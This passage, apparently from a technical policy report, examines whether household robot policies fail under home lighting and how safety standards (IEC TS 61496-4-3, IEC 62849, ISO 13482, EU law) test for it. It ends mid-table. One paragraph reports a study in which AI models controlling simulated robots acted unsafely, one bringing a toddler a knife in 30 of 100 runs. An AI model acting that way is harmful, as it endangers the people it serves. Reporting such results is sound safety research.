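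Eye doctors face a similar problem, because patients often complain that they see worse at home than their test results suggest. Bhorade, Perlmutter and colleagues (2013), in *Differences in vision between clinic and home and the effect of lighting*, tested 175 older patients in both places between 2005 and 2009. The median home had 4.3 times less light than the clinic where they tested distance vision, and 2.8 times less where they tested near vision. Patients scored worse at home on every vision test, and lighting was the most important factor in most of them. At least 85% of the homes were dimmer than recommended.

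If a robot laboratory is brighter than homes by the same ratios, a camera with locked exposure would record average pixel values 37% to 48% lower at home. Yang and colleagues' Diffusion Policy failed most of its trials after a smaller darkening combined with moved shadows. Cowling's cameras, two cheap webcams on automatic exposure, compensated for most of a much larger drop in light, so they could easily correct for the ordinary dimness of homes. Without correction, that dimness is quite possibly more than a policy can tolerate.

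Lighting also differs greatly between homes. In *Evening home lighting adversely impacts the circadian system and sleep* (Cain, McGlashan and colleagues, 2020), people in 59 Melbourne homes wore light sensors on their clothes. Average melanopic illuminance, which weights light by its effect on the body clock, varied 20-fold between homes in the three hours before bedtime. Based on the lamp types recorded in the study, that range corresponds to roughly 8 to 150 ordinary lux near the eyes, which may differ from the light on a kitchen counter.

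The light can vary nearly as much within one house. *The Ancient Town Residential Environment of the Elderly in Xiangxi Tujia* reports daylight measurements from traditional Chinese houses. In one, the hall averaged 450 lx and the bedroom 42 lx. A robot carrying a cup from the hall to the bedroom would go through an elevenfold drop in light in a few seconds. Cowling spread a drop of about the same size over two days.

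### What laboratories leave out

Dimness is the easiest part of home lighting to reproduce. Other conditions are more awkward, and researchers often close the curtains to keep them out:

- **Sun patches.** Direct sun often falls on only part of a counter, and the patch moves during the day. Demonstrations recorded in half an hour would contain it in only one place.
- **Windows behind objects.** A bright window makes automatic exposure darken the whole image. If exposure falls eightfold, a white cup in front of the window drops from a pixel value of 180 to about 70, so the cup gets darker in the image as the room gets brighter.
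- **Mixed lamps.** On about a quarter of the evenings Cain and colleagues recorded, no single type of lamp clearly predominated.
- **LED flicker.** Some dimmed LED lamps pulse at a rate unrelated to the mains frequency, so a camera's flicker setting may not remove the bands they cause.
- **Glossy surfaces.** A steel sink or a wet counter reflects lamps as bright spots, which move across the surface as a wrist camera moves.
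- **Dirty lenses.** Grease and fingerprints scatter light from a lamp or window over the image.

Swenor, Yonge and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Home Environment Assessment for the Visually Impaired (HEAVI)*, give some idea of how common such problems are. They visited 20 homes in and around Baltimore and Washington, and asked the residents not to tidy up and to leave the lights as usual. Lighting and handrails were the most frequent hazards for people with poor sight, with more than 30% of the items in each group judged hazardous. Dark corners and glare also cause trouble for robots, although robots don't see as people do.

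In a home, lighting and contrast almost never change without other things changing too. When a robot moves to a new kitchen, the light from the window is different, but so are the counter, the cups and the arrangement of furniture. Even in one kitchen, the lamps come on around the time dirty dishes pile up and people walk through the room.

Studies disagree about how much harm such changes do in combination. In Xie and colleagues' simulator, two changes together were usually about as hard as the harder one alone. For 16 of 21 pairs, success differed from that level by no more than 6%. *LIBERO-Plus* found more harm when the camera was moved and the light changed together. If the harder change alone had determined success, OpenVLA-OFT would have succeeded in about 57% of trials, but it succeeded in only 40%. Neither result comes from a home, and they differ enough to make any forecast from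 single-factor tests unreliable.

### Robots tested in homes

*On Bringing Robots Home* (Shafiullah, Rai and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to measure a learned robot's performance in ordinary homes. The researchers used their system, Dobb-E, to run a mobile robot on 109 tasks in ten homes in and around New York. For each task, a person recorded about five minutes of demonstrations in the home, and the robot adapted for about another fifteen. It succeeded 81% of the time. The researchers counted strong shadows among the problems they think laboratories tend to overlook.

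The 81% was measured in real homes, but it doesn't measure tolerance to unfamiliar light, because the robot had just learned each task in the same room and usually under much the same light. It might have done worse if someone had recorded the demonstrations in the morning and run the robot after dark.

π0.5 had to manage without demonstrations from the home. Black and colleagues ran their controlled comparisons in mock kitchens and bedrooms, and their final test in three real homes that were not in the training data. This comes closer to what a buyer would experience. However, the scores combine everything that was new about each home, not just the light.

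Physical Intelligence, the company behind these models, states in *π\*0.6* (2025) that this successor can fold laundry in real homes. Its main measurement is that letting the robot learn from its own attempts roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. This compares two ways of training, so it doesn't show how performance changes between rooms or under different lighting. Promotional videos provide even less evidence. A clip of a robot clearing a sunlit table shows that it succeeded at least once, but viewers can't work out a success rate without knowing the number of attempts.

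As an intermediate step, Pumacay and colleagues set up a workbench, a dining table and a study table with several natural changes at once, and compared PerAct's results there with its results under matching combinations in simulation. For the combination that included light colour, $R^2$ was 0.83. However, the robot only had to slide a block to a target, and researchers had arranged the scenes. Hickok's real trials also took place in a setting missing from the training data, and the four learned policies succeeded in 16% to 53% of trials under constant light.

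### Errors in both directions

People often assume that a laboratory makes robots look better than they are. For lighting, it can also make them look worse. The success rate in a home is an average over the conditions that occur there:

$$S_{\text{home}}=\sum_{c}p_c\,S_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of tasks that take place under condition $c$ and $S_c$ is the success rate under it. Laboratory tests estimate $S_c$, but only measurements in homes can supply $p_c$. Here is an invented example:

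| Condition | Share of tasks at home | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary light | 60% | 90% |
| Dim light | 35% | 85% |
| Sun patch on the counter | 5% | 20% |

This robot would succeed in about 85% of its tasks at home. A laboratory that never tested a sun patch would predict 88%, and one that gave all three conditions equal weight would predict 65%. The sun patch affects only one task in twenty but accounts for about a quarter of failures. The owner might also notice those failures more, because they would happen at the same time every sunny day.

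Laboratory results can be too pessimistic because researchers often lock the camera's exposure, search for the worst lamp position or use intense pure colours, as in *Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation*. Many of the tested policies also learned from a few dozen recordings in one room, while a company selling household robots would probably use far more varied data.

Other laboratory choices make a policy look better than it would in a home. The test lamps often resemble the training lamps, the lens is clean, and an engineer puts the camera back in place if someone knocks it. If a team tunes its policy against the same few lighting conditions that it later reports, the policy may work poorly under others.

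Plausible worries about home lighting can prove too pessimistic when tested, as a study of eye tests shows. Reddingius, Rathore and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the resilience of portable vision tests to an uncontrolled home environment*, expected two portable tests of contrast vision to become unreliable outside the clinic. They had 107 young adults take the tests in a furnished apartment on a university campus, at light levels from 0.09 to 2,649 lx. Scores on the paper test changed clearly only in near darkness, at 1 lx or less. The result doesn't carry over to robots, because human eyes adapt far better than a webcam.

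### A paired study

To find out how well laboratory lighting tests predict performance in homes, researchers would have to run the same robots in both places and change the light separately from everything else. They could do it like this:

1. Choose several policies that differ in their tolerance of light, and fix the tasks, the definition of success and the camera settings.
2. Test each policy in the laboratory under normal light, dim light, side light and a simulated sun patch. From the results, publish a prediction of how much success each policy will lose in homes.
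3. Visit at least 20 homes with the same robot and the same set of cups and plates. In each home, run every policy under two kinds of light that the residents actually use, such as daylight and evening lamps, with the objects in the same marked positions. Alternate between the two with blinds and switches where possible.
4. Repeat some trials with the residents' own dishes, to see whether new objects make the loss from lighting worse.
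5. Keep the same records as in a laboratory test, and leave a light sensor in the kitchen for a few weeks to learn how often each condition occurs.

Since the objects and furniture stay the same within each home, the difference in a policy's performance between daylight and evening can be attributed to the light. Comparing that difference with the published prediction would show whether the laboratory tests overestimated the effect of lighting, underestimated it or got it about right, and whether they at least ranked the policies correctly.

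The number of homes matters more than the number of trials in each. Suppose lighting lowers a policy's success from 70% to 50% on average, but the drop varies between homes with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 20 trials under each light in 20 homes, the margin of error for the average drop is about 10 points. If the researchers ran all 800 trials in a single home, they would measure the drop in that home well, but the margin of error for homes in general would be about 30 points.

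At Cowling's pace, 800 trials take 16 hours per policy, not counting travel and setup. A furnished apartment like the one Reddingius and colleagues used would be an easier place to start, because it would have realistic sun patches and evening light, and researchers could still put every object back where it was. But it would have only one kitchen, so it couldn't replace the visits to homes.

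## What existing safety and performance standards test

A success rate counts all failures equally, however serious they are. Suppose a household robot is tidying a dimly lit bedroom. A laboratory would record one failed trial if the robot dropped a sock on the way to the basket, if it stopped because its cameras couldn't make out the room, or if it didn't see a child sitting on the carpet and kept driving. After the first two failures, someone would have to pick up the sock or switch on a lamp, but the third could hurt the child.

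A protective device is a sensor system meant to detect people and bring a machine to a safe state. Machinery standards call it a failure to danger if a fault or disturbance prevents the device from making the machine safe when it should, for example if a robot keeps driving towards a child. If a tidying robot stops in the dark, its protective device has worked correctly even though the tidying is unfinished.

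The term doesn't cover every accident. A robot that misjudges the edge of a table and lets go of a pot of hot soup can scald someone even if its protective device works. Poor light can therefore cause harm through the policy that moves the arm or through the sensors that detect people. Nearly all experiments on lighting have tested only the policy.

### Stereo cameras that guard a machine

In 2022, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical products, published detailed light tests for one type of sensor that detects people. The tests are in the technical specification IEC TS 61496-4-3. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery — Electro-Sensitive Protective Equipment* (2024) reproduces the text unchanged.

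The specification applies to stereo cameras that guard a machine, such as a factory robot. Two cameras a fixed distance apart view the same area. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one, so the device can calculate the distance from the shift:

$$Z=\frac{fB}{s}$$

Here $Z$ is the distance to the object, $B$ the distance between the cameras, $f$ the focal length in pixels and $s$ the shift in pixels. With cameras 20 cm apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 4 m away shifts by 50 pixels. To measure the shift, the software has to find the same point in both images, which is difficult if the surface has little contrast. Some devices project a pattern onto the scene to add contrast.

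The installer sets up a detection zone, a volume of space near the machine. If the device detects an object of at least a stated size in the zone, two output switches turn off and the machine stops. The switches also turn off if the device loses power.

Darkness is a difficult case for such a device. A simple program that looks for people would find nobody in the black images, and if the device treated that as an empty zone, it would fail to danger. It therefore has to detect when its images are unusable. A learned policy normally has no such check and outputs a next movement whatever image it receives.

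The specification sets different requirements for different amounts of light:

| Illuminance | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 lx | May stop the machine, must not fail to danger | Living room in the evening (about 30 lx) |
| 100 to 1,500 lx | Must work normally | Office desk (500 lx) |
| Above 1,500 lx, up to direct sunlight | May stop the machine, must not fail to danger | Floor in full sun (up to 100,000 lx) |

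Many homes are darker than 100 lx in the evening, so a device that only just met the requirement could stop a robot every night. This would be safe but would make the robot nearly useless. A manufacturer can claim a wider range, for example from 10 lx, but the device must then pass the tests at that limit.

The specification also requires that automatic camera adjustments not weaken detection. In dim light, a camera might drop from 30 to 15 images a second so that the shutter can stay open longer. The device has to detect people moving at up to 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, a person covers about 5 cm between images at 30 images a second and 11 cm at 15. The manufacturer therefore has to state a worst-case response time that accounts for the frame rate and surroundings.

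### Seventeen light tests

Seven of the specification's 17 light tests check that the device keeps working, and ten check that it doesn't fail to danger. The table groups similar tests.

| What the tester does | Light | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeps a lamp's beam across the background | 1,500 lx | Keep working |
| Casts a shadow on the background | 1,500 lx, at most 750 lx in the shadow | Keep working |
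| Lights the background with a flashing beacon | No lux value | Keep working |
| Shines an incandescent lamp at the cameras | 1,500 lx | Keep working |
| Shines each of two types of fluorescent lamp at the cameras | 750 lx | Keep working |
| Dims the room | 100 lx | Keep working |
| Dims the room further until the device stops the machine | Below 100 lx | No failure to danger |
| Shines brighter lamps at the background and the cameras (four tests) | 3,000 lx | No failure to danger |
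| Points a laser pointer at the background, then at the cameras | Up to 1 milliwatt at the cameras | No failure to danger |
| Shines a flashing beacon at the cameras from 3 m away | No lux value | No failure to danger |
| Considers direct sunlight on the background | 100,000 lx | No failure to danger |
| Switches on the pattern projector of an identical device | No lux value | No failure to danger |

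In the shadow test, the tester holds a ball in front of a lamp. The shadow must be larger than the smallest object the device must detect but cover less than half the background area of the smallest detection zone. A shadow with half the light of its surroundings would lower a grey floor's pixel value from 140 to about 102.

A stereo camera can in principle distinguish a shadow on the floor from a person, however dark the shadow is, because the shadow is at the same distance as the floor. A policy that gets no distance measurements has to learn the difference from its demonstrations, and the side-light trials in *Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* showed that this can fail badly.

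The shadow test is mild compared with the lighting in homes. It requires the lit area to get only twice as much light as the shadow, while a patch of direct sun can be 200 times as bright as a room at 500 lx. The tester also uses a white object on a grey background, which is easy to see. None of the 17 tests combines a cast shadow with a grey object on a grey background.

The most extreme condition in the specification is direct sunlight on the background, at 100,000 lx. A manufacturer can meet this requirement with an analysis of the optics and electronics instead of a test at that level. A general rule also forbids failure to danger in direct sunlight, but the tests that shine a lamp at the cameras reach only 3,000 lx. Low winter sun through a patio door could shine straight into a robot's cameras and be many times brighter.

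The tests use incandescent and fluorescent lamps, flashing beacons and laser pointers. None specifies an LED lamp as a light source, although LEDs are common in homes and some pulse when dimmed.

Two related requirements cover other conditions found in kitchens. On a checkerboard floor, a stereo camera's software may match a tile in one image with its neighbour in the other and calculate the wrong distance. Dirt on the lens can also weaken detection. In either case, the device must stop the machine within five seconds. If dirt blocks its view completely, the device must react within its normal response time.

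### A grey ball on a grey floor

In the tests, a cylinder 14 mm across represents a finger, a metre-long cone that widens from 50 to 117 mm represents a leg, and a ball up to 200 mm across on a thin rod represents a whole body. Some tests use white, black or reflective objects, but in the low-contrast tests the object and the background each reflect between 27% and 33% of the light.

A camera can still see a grey ball against a grey floor because the ball's curved surface catches the light unevenly. An annex to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition works this out for a large hall with lamps spread evenly over the ceiling. A patch of surface tilted by an angle $\varphi$ away from the ceiling has the brightness

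$$I(\varphi)=I_0\,\frac{1+\cos\varphi}{2}$$

where $I_0$ is the brightness of a level surface. The top of the ball is as bright as the floor, and its sides are half as bright. A camera looking straight down therefore sees a disc that gets darker towards the rim.

According to the annex, contrast reaches its theoretical minimum when the ball doesn't change the average brightness of the image. If the ball and the floor have the same paint, the formula puts the disc's average brightness at five sixths of the floor's, so the ball looks slightly darker. If the ball reflects 20% more light than the floor, the two averages match, and only the shading distinguishes the ball from the floor. The permitted range includes such pairs, for example a floor that reflects 27% of the light and a ball that reflects 32.4%.

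At home, the equivalent might be a child in a grey jumper on a grey carpet. Another worst case in the annex is dark hair and light skin, where the side of the head is 1.2 times as bright as the top. Zhao and colleagues' policy had a similar problem with a black cable tie on a black table, although the most likely result there was a failed task.

### What the detection probability means

Inside the detection zone, the device must detect each test object with a probability of at least $1-2.9\times10^{-7}$, which allows about three misses in ten million. This probability describes how accurately the device measures positions. It is not an accident rate, and it doesn't include the chance that a component breaks.

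The figure comes from a calculation with four steps:

1. Each time the device measures the position of an object, it makes a small random error. The calculation assumes that these errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. If an object is exactly at the border of the detection zone, half of the measurements will place it outside. With no further precautions, the device would detect it only half the time.
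3. The manufacturer therefore adds a tolerance zone around the detection zone. If the device measures an object anywhere in this extra space, it also stops the machine.
4. If the tolerance zone is $5\sigma$ wide, the device misses an object at the border only when the error exceeds $5\sigma$ in the outward direction.

The probability of detection is then

$$P=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_{-\infty}^{5}e^{-z^2/2}\,dz\approx1-2.9\times10^{-7}$$

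In the earlier example, an error of one pixel in the shift changes the distance at 4 m by about 8 cm. If the software typically finds the matching point to within 0.2 pixels, $\sigma$ is 1.6 cm and the tolerance zone has to be 8 cm wide. If dim, grainy images doubled the matching error, the zone would have to be 16 cm wide. The manufacturer has to allow for the limits of illumination when calculating these errors, so the tolerance zone includes the effect of poor light.

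To find $\sigma$, the specification suggests 1,000 distance measurements of a grey object at least 50 cm in front of a grey background. The object is at the device's maximum distance and in the corner of the image. Any constant error, such as measuring objects 2 cm too far away, goes into a separate part of the tolerance zone.

A thousand measurements can't confirm the detection probability directly, because an outward error of more than $5\sigma$ would occur only about once in 3.5 million measurements under the assumed normal distribution. The probability therefore depends on the errors following that distribution far beyond the measured range. A reflection or a repeated pattern could cause occasional large errors that don't fit it, which is one reason the specification also requires a design analysis and separate tests for such conditions.

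It also deals separately with component faults, including stuck pixels, wrong camera settings and a frozen image. A frozen image would be especially dangerous because the device could keep analysing a picture of an empty room after a child had walked in. If ageing parts weaken detection, the device must identify the problem within five seconds and lock the machine in its stopped state.

### How far away people have to stay

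Another annex explains how to place the detection zone so that the machine stops before a person can reach it. The distance is

$$S_0=KT+C+C_{tz}+d$$

Here $K$ is a person's approach speed and $T$ is the time the whole system needs to stop. $C$ allows for an arm reaching forward, $C_{tz}$ is the width of the tolerance zone, and $d$ is the size of the smallest object the device can detect. For whole-body detection, the annex uses 1,600 mm per second for $K$ and 850 mm for $C$.

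Suppose the system takes half a second to stop, the tolerance zone is 100 mm wide and the smallest detectable object is 200 mm across. The distance is then 800 + 850 + 100 + 200 = 1,950 mm. Most of it comes from walking speed and arm length. Doubling the tolerance zone because of poor light would add only 100 mm.

A factory can keep people 2 m away from a working robot, but a household robot has to come closer to hand someone a cup. It needs to detect people and move safely near them, for example by limiting its speed and force.

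### Why the specification doesn't fit a household robot

IEC TS 61496-4-3 doesn't cover protective devices that move. A household robot carries its cameras from room to room, so the background, the viewing angle and the light keep changing. The specification mentions changing backgrounds and colour cameras as cases that may need additional tests.

It also leaves out complex classification of objects. A camera that guards a factory robot doesn't need to distinguish a person from a chair, because anything large enough in the detection zone stops the machine. A household robot can't stop for every chair, so it has to identify a child among the furniture. Poor light may do the most harm to this kind of task. In simulations by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, robots in low light had far more trouble finding objects than driving to a given point.

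Where IEC TS 61496-4-3 lacks the necessary provisions, it refers manufacturers to IEC TS 62998-1, the IEC's broader specification for safety-related sensors. A manufacturer might therefore use IEC TS 62998-1 to argue that a moving camera is safe. But passing the 17 light tests with the camera fixed to a stand wouldn't show that the camera detects people reliably while the robot drives.

Even for fixed cameras, IEC TS 61496-4-3 recommends an independent expert review because the technology is so complex. It describes the devices as unsuitable for safety-related use if a high level of confidence cannot be established.

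### A lighting test for household robots

The second edition of IEC 62849, published in November 2025, adds six test methods for household robots, including one for "lighting effects". Others cover obstacle avoidance and driving up a ramp. The Slovak standards office, ÚNMS SR, has published the edition as *Performance evaluation methods of robots for household and similar use* (2026).

Only the headings of the lighting test, clause 7.4, are public. They list sections on lighting conditions, equipment and the test method, along with a drawing of a pendant light. The light levels, number of runs and scoring method are in the full text, which is for sale. The standard also lists IEC TS 61496-4-3 as a document it relies on, but the public part doesn't show whether the light levels, the test objects or something else come from that document.

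The lighting test probably measures how well a robot drives under different lighting, because its clause is in the navigation chapter, after tests of how accurately a robot holds its course, returns to its base and avoids obstacles. The other test chapters cover mobility and energy use, and none covers grasping. A robot could therefore do well in the lighting test and still fail to grasp a cup on a dark counter.

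The standard describes how to measure performance but sets no minimum, so a robot can't fail the lighting test. It also explicitly excludes safety. Published results could still help buyers compare two robots, as long as both manufacturers used the same method.

IEC 62849 covers indoor robots on wheels or tracks that are at most 1.75 m tall and 70 cm wide and drive no faster than 1.5 m/s. This would include a wheeled robot with arms, but not a humanoid that walks. The standard also excludes wet and dry cleaning robots. Its introduction leaves artificial intelligence and reliability to a future edition.

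### ISO 13482 and its revision

The main international safety standard is ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition applies to personal care robots, which include mobile servant robots, wearable robots that support the body and robots that carry people. According to BSI, the British standards body, it describes the hazards of these robots and sets requirements to reduce the risks to an acceptable level. It deals mainly with harm to people, but also covers pets and property where appropriate.

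A revision will extend the standard to service robots in homes and businesses. ISO members voted on a draft of the revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, between August and November 2024. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025 and still listed it in the approval phase in June 2026.

The contents list of the 2024 draft has several sections where requirements for lighting could appear:

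- **Environmental conditions** has subsections on safe design, safeguards, information for users, and verification.
- **Environmental sensing** covers the detection of objects and of the surface the robot drives on.
- **Autonomous decisions and actions** could apply when a robot mistakes one object for another.
- **Localization and navigation** could apply when a robot loses its way in the dark.

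None of the headings mentions light, but the clauses under them might. A summary on a site that sells the draft refers to safe operation under various environmental conditions and lists noise, emissions, extreme temperatures and electromagnetic disturbances. It doesn't mention light either, but a sales summary is weak evidence of what a 124-page document requires.

The draft also has a section on how reliable a robot's safety functions must be. Its headings list three factors: how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, and whether the person could avoid it. A baby on the floor can't step out of the way, so detecting one would presumably require a more reliable function than detecting an alert adult. A binding annex to the draft sets out performance requirements for these functions.

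### Test methods without a light level

A separate technical report, ISO/TR 23482-1 (ISO, 2020), describes ways to test robots against the 2014 edition. It sets general conditions for all tests: a temperature between 10 and 30 °C, relative humidity up to 80%, and a floor with a specified amount of friction. These conditions do not include a light level, so two laboratories could test the same robot, one at 100 lx and the other at 1,000 lx, and both would meet them.

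The report calls for tests under the worst operating conditions where applicable. The manufacturer chooses the tests and their settings based on a risk assessment, a systematic study of what could go wrong. A manufacturer that identifies dim light as a hazard should test in it, but the general test conditions won't make up for an assessment that overlooks light.

Judging by their titles, several of the tests look relevant to lighting. They cover the integration of protective sensors, the distance at which a robot stops before an obstacle, safety-related navigation and object identification. Individual methods may set their own light levels. The object identification method is less than a page long.

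ISO also warned in 2020 that few laboratories had tried the methods. Suitable test facilities were too scarce to run formal comparisons, in which several laboratories test the same robot and compare results. Without such comparisons, a passed test is weaker evidence, since another laboratory might have failed the same robot.

### Criticism of the revision

In May 2026, the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee criticised the revision in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships*. He argues that safety in a home depends on how the robot changes what a person does and how the person changes what the robot perceives, so it can't be a property of the robot alone. Lee doesn't discuss lighting, but his point applies to it, because someone who leans over the counter to help the robot may block the lamp and cast a shadow over the cup it is reaching for.

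The contents list of the 2024 draft includes a verification subsection for most of the general hazards and a separate chapter on verification. According to the article's introduction, the revision sets no limits and proposes no testing methods for the complexities of human-robot collaboration, which readers could easily take to mean that it contains no tests. Lee's own claim is narrower. He acknowledges that the standard covers hazards and risk assessment, but he finds no binding criteria or test methods for hazards that arise from the relationship between person and robot.

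Lee's criticism is more convincing about the variety of homes. An engineer can limit a factory robot to a known task, space and group of people, but a household robot has to work around children, older people, visitors, pets and clutter, which Lee regards as normal conditions. Dim rooms belong on that list too, because most of the older patients' homes that Bhorade and colleagues visited had less light than recommended, and older people are among the main intended users of care robots. Lee adds that older people are not systematically represented in the groups writing the standard.

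*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025. Most concerned physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards. The review also found that key safety standards were being adapted more slowly than the technology was developing.

### The draft standard for household robots

The IEC is also preparing a safety standard for household robots, IEC 63682. It would join the IEC 60335 series on household appliance safety. The German edition of the draft, VDE's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), appeared in May 2026, and people in Germany could submit objections until 15 July.

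The draft standard's published scope covers reasonably foreseeable hazards that arise when manufacturers add robotic technology to indoor appliances. Dark hallways and sunlit kitchens are foreseeable in a home, so lighting would fit within this scope. However, the summary doesn't list individual requirements, so it is unclear whether the draft includes a light test.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, still a working draft in April 2026, is meant to collect the rules that industrial and service robots have in common. The service robots it covers include those for people of any age or ability. A common rule on protective sensors could eventually apply to both factory and household robots, but a light range that suits a factory hall would not cover the light levels in many living rooms in the evening.

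## Whether product standards could require lighting tests for household robots

Product standards are voluntary unless a law gives manufacturers a reason to follow them. The European Union gives them one by presuming that products that follow approved standards comply with the law unless someone shows otherwise. The United States relies mainly on voluntary standards for consumer products and writes mandatory rules when those standards are inadequate. Either approach could lead manufacturers to adopt a lighting test for household robots, but only if the case for the test is strong enough.

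### How a standard gains legal force in Europe

New machines in the EU will soon have to comply with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), so a directive from 2006 is still in force in December 2026. The regulation sets broad safety requirements and leaves the details to standards, which gain legal effect in four steps:

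1. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations for a standard that covers some of the legal requirements.
2. The organisations write one or adopt an international one.
3. The Commission assesses the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Lawyers then call it a harmonised standard.
4. Authorities presume that a product built to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

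A harmonised lighting test would remain formally voluntary, because a manufacturer may still prove safety in another way. For some listed types of machine, though, a manufacturer that doesn't fully follow harmonised standards must pay an independent testing organisation, called a notified body, to assess the product. For types on a stricter list, a notified body must always assess the product. Makers of unlisted machines assess their own products.

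The Commission can also accept a standard only in part. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), it has published such a restriction for a standard on garden shredders. It could similarly restrict a robot standard with weak rules on light, and following that standard would then no longer be enough to show compliance for the excluded part. If the standards organisations refuse a request for a standard or miss the deadline, the Commission can write its own technical specifications.

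In April 2026, the Commission was still preparing its first list of harmonised standards under the new regulation. Reviewers had nearly finished checking about 670 existing standards, and the Commission expected to restrict some of them because they don't cover new requirements such as AI safety. EUROGIP reported in August that the regulation still had no harmonised standard on AI.

Many household robots may fall outside the Machinery Regulation, which excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment already covers them. A tidying robot with Wi-Fi could well count as such an appliance. The low-voltage and radio laws also work through harmonised standards, often from the appliance series that the draft IEC 63682 would join, so a lighting test in that draft might reach more household robots than one in a machinery standard. Under the general law on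 consumer products, too, products that follow a listed European standard are presumed safe for the risks the standard covers, according to an April decision by the European Union (2026).

### What the AI Act now requires of machines

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including requirements for accuracy and robustness. These would have applied directly to AI that performs a safety function in a machine, such as a vision system that detects people. The EU changed this in July 2026 to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

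The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block the Commission's text by objecting within two months, or four if either extends the period. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act until machinery standards on AI exist. A robustness requirement would give a lighting test a legal basis, but a standard would still have to specify the light levels, the objects and the pass mark.

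The Machinery Regulation also covers robot autonomy and systems whose behaviour changes as they learn. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* describes it as a necessary update, but one that does not regulate robots comprehensively.

### How the United States relies on voluntary standards

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) doesn't approve most products before sale. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, it must rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing a mandatory one if following the voluntary standard would adequately reduce the risk of injury and most manufacturers are likely to do so.

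If either condition fails, the CPSC can write its own rule, but it must find that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs and that the rule is the least burdensome way to reduce the risk adequately. The CPSC has not written a mandatory lighting test for household robots, and it would struggle to make those findings without injury data.

Retailers and insurers in the United States can insist on a lighting test even when the law does not require it. The CPSC can also seek a recall of a robot with a dangerous defect, even if the robot met a standard. A company that learns of such a defect must report it.

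### Five premises

The case for requiring a lighting test rests on five premises:

1. Light changes that occur in homes make robot policies fail.
2. Some of these failures can injure people, and no independent safety function catches them.
3. Two laboratories that test the same robot would get the same result.
4. A robot that passes the test is safer in use.
5. The benefit exceeds the cost, and no alternative works better.

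A rule that bans unsafe robots from sale needs all five. A rule that only informs buyers can do without the premise about injuries.

### Do household lighting changes make policies fail?

Laboratory tests have produced severe failures under conditions that also occur in homes. Side light stopped the KTH team's robot in all 40 trials, and halving the lamps cut the success rate of Jin and colleagues' robot from 70% to 20%.

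A sceptic can object that nobody has yet measured how often robots fail in ordinary homes when only the lighting changes. Automatic exposure on cheap webcams compensated for most of an elevenfold drop in room light before the images reached Cowling's policies. Some newer policies, such as ImageWAM, lost almost no performance when the lighting changed in simulation. If better cameras and more varied training data are already solving the problem, a standard might no longer be needed by the time it takes effect.

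But in the first *LIBERO-Plus* comparison, policies' success rates under changed light ranged from 4% to 92%, and a good score in normal light was no guide to which policies would fail. Some robots on sale would therefore probably fail in ordinary household light, although the evidence doesn't show that most would. The success of automatic exposure is a reason to test the complete robot with its own camera settings, because that is what a household buys.

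### Can such failures injure someone?

A robot that misunderstands its surroundings can do something dangerous while carrying out an ordinary request. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when they answered written questions about the scenarios, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often failed to understand their environment and acted much less safely. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

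The knife result shows that a model can give safe answers in writing and still act dangerously when it has to interpret a scene. It is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home, because Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures. The study also did not test lighting. Poor light could plausibly cause similar misunderstandings, but showing that would require running the same scenarios in bright and dim rooms.

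An engineer might object that a well-designed robot doesn't depend on its policy for safety. Limits on speed and force can make a collision harmless, and a separate protective device can stop the arm when it gets near a person. Then a policy that fails in the dark would drop a sock but wouldn't hurt anyone.

This works well against collisions and less well against other dangers. A device that only measures the distance to a person can't distinguish a spoon from a knife in the gripper. Stopping the robot whenever someone was within reach would prevent it from ever handing anyone a cup, but allowing slow approaches would also let it approach someone with a knife. Force limits don't prevent scalds from a tipped pot.

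The protective device may also fail in the same light as the policy, particularly if the two share cameras. Suppose glare affects 1% of tasks. In glare, the policy makes a dangerous movement 10% of the time and the device misses the person 10% of the time, while neither ever fails in other light. Each then fails in one task in 1,000 overall. If the failures were independent, both would happen together in one task in a million. In fact, the rate is

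$$0.01\times0.1\times0.1=\frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

which is a hundred times higher. These numbers are invented, but the calculation explains why a safety case can't simply multiply two failure rates measured in mixed lighting. A device with its own infrared light source or a touch-sensitive bumper would share fewer weaknesses with the policy.

A household robot could plausibly injure someone if its vision policy fails when the lighting changes, especially if it is handling sharp or hot objects, but no experiment has measured how often this would happen. Injury is most plausible with robots that have no independent way to detect people.

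### Would two laboratories agree?

Laboratories can reproduce lighting well if a standard specifies the right details. The specification for stereo cameras states how much light the test objects and backgrounds reflect. IEC 62849, the performance standard for household robots that ÚNMS SR has published, recommends a test area of several connected rooms with furniture of set dimensions. For small tabletop tasks, Huang and colleagues' cheap light box would be enough.

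Random variation in test results is harder to control. Suppose a standard requires at least 18 successes in 20 trials. If a robot passes this test with probability $q$, two laboratories testing it independently will reach different results with probability $2q(1-q)$.

| Robot's true success rate | Chance of passing | Chance that two laboratories disagree |
|---|---|---|
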